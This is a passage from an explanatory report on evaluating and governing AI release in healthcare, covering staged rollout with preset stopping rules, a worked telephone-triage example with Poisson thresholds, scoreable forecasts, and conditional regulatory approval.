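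The range is wide, but doctors have to review only 300 cases instead of 10,000. If they conclude that the new advice would cause no extra failures in 290 of them, the upper limit falls to 210 failures, or 2.1%. This lower limit relies on their judgement, and on clinicians responding to the new model as they did to the old one. The method works less well for long chats, because a different first answer can lead to an entirely different conversation.

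Researchers can also follow an AI system through several versions. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) recommends registries and "living" reviews, which researchers update as new evidence arrives. If a benefit persists across several versions, which a single trial can't establish, it is more likely to persist in the next one.

### A release in stages

In a staged release, a developer starts with a small group of users and adds more if nothing goes wrong. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) explains that this gives the developer more time to notice problems, and that the developer can update or withdraw a model that runs on a service it controls. The developer loses that control once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), because anyone can keep a copy. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks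 to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) says developers must also be willing not to release the model at all.

A developer's willingness to act on a bad result is easier to check if the developer sets a stopping rule in advance. Otherwise, a company that has spent months on a product may find reasons to dismiss the result. People interviewed by the Ada Lovelace Institute said that evaluations don't always change companies' release decisions.

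Take an imaginary telephone service where nurses decide which callers need emergency care. A "serious miss" is a caller whom a nurse tells to stay at home but a hospital admits as an emergency within three days. Without AI, this happens in 20 of every 10,000 calls. The service wants to introduce an AI adviser and publishes these rules:

| Stage | How the service uses the AI | Condition for going on |
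|---|---|---|
| 1. Silent running | It analyses 5,000 calls, but nurses don't see the advice | Advice is ready in time for 99% of calls |
| 2. Small release | Nurses see the advice in 5,000 randomly chosen calls | Fewer than 16 serious misses |
| 3. Wider release | Nurses see the advice in 100,000 randomly chosen calls | Fewer than 230 serious misses |
| 4. General release | Nurses see the advice in all calls | The service publishes one-year results on time, and they are satisfactory |

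The first stage, silent running, finds technical faults without affecting callers. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends it to check for delays and missing data in a hospital's own systems, but notes that measuring the benefits requires a separate comparison.

At the nurses' usual rate, the second stage would produce about 10 serious misses. Chance alone could make that 7 or 13, so the service has to choose a limit that allows for luck. The Poisson distribution gives the chance of stopping under different rules:

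| Stop when serious misses reach | If the AI makes no difference | If the AI doubles the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 21% | 96% |
| 16 | 5% | 84% |
| 21 | 0.2% | 44% |

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) finds this difficulty in any threshold, which disrupts safe work if it is low and lets danger through if it is high. Sixteen is a compromise, and the service can stop as soon as the count reaches it, since the count can't fall.

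If the AI doubles the rate of serious misses, the second stage will lead to about 10 extra misses, or fewer if the service stops early. Releasing it immediately for a million calls a year would lead to 2,000 extra misses a year. The third stage is needed to detect smaller increases. If the AI raises the rate by 25%, the second stage has only about a 20% chance of stopping it, compared with about 90% for the third. The service should also compare these counts with calls from the same weeks in which nurses had no AI, because a flu outbreak could raise the rate for everyone.

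Staged release is much less useful against catastrophes. Halting a release after the third disaster would be too late, and someone planning an attack may wait for the general release. For such dangers, the stopping rule has to be based on test results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI companies' safety frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds used in aviation and nuclear power.

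### Forecasts that others can score

The developer of the telephone adviser could also publish a forecast before the second stage. Suppose the developer predicts 15 serious misses per 10,000 calls, with an 80% chance that the rate will be between 10 and 22. If the rate in the third stage is 19, the forecast was somewhat optimistic, but the real rate was within the predicted range. One result is only weak evidence about the developer's tests. Over 20 such forecasts, about 16 of the ranges should contain the real rate. If only 8 did, buyers would have good reason to distrust the next forecast.

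*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) recommends requiring developers to state, before a system goes into critical use, which claims their tests support and why the tests are valid evidence for them. If developers also included a numerical forecast and a date, others could check the claim later, as OpenAI's researchers did with their deployment simulation. Developers would have to register their forecasts with someone else so that they couldn't drop the ones that failed.

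### Approval on condition of later evidence

The FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease before the final outcomes are known if the drug improves a proxy outcome, such as the size of a tumour. The manufacturer must then run further trials, and the FDA can withdraw its approval if they don't confirm a benefit to patients. A regulator could similarly approve an AI tool after good test results and a successful small release. The approval would lapse on a set date unless the developer had shown better outcomes by then.

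Unlike a drug, an AI tool may change during its trials. The FDA's guidance on AI medical devices addresses this with a *predetermined change control plan*. As Gasser and colleagues describe it, the plan sets out in advance which changes a system will undergo and how to validate them. This works for regular adjustments to a tool that reads X-rays. Such a plan is harder to write for a chatbot whose developer may replace the whole model, so a replacement could need new tests and another small release.

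Someone also has to collect the later evidence. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) makes developers responsible for monitoring changes in the model's performance, and the organisations that use it responsible for checking whether it's safe in their daily work. It treats tracking health outcomes as a long-term ideal because the data are scattered across organisations. A conditional approval would give developers a strong reason to pay for that work.

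The regulator must also be able to enforce the condition. *Who Can Say No?* warns that a contract binds only those who sign it, and that a laboratory facing an expensive stop could withdraw or move the work elsewhere. It also questions how well safeguards from slower industries will transfer to the most advanced AI, since they were designed for risks that people could describe in advance and mostly undo. Although a hospital can switch off an X-ray tool that performs poorly, a regulator can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.
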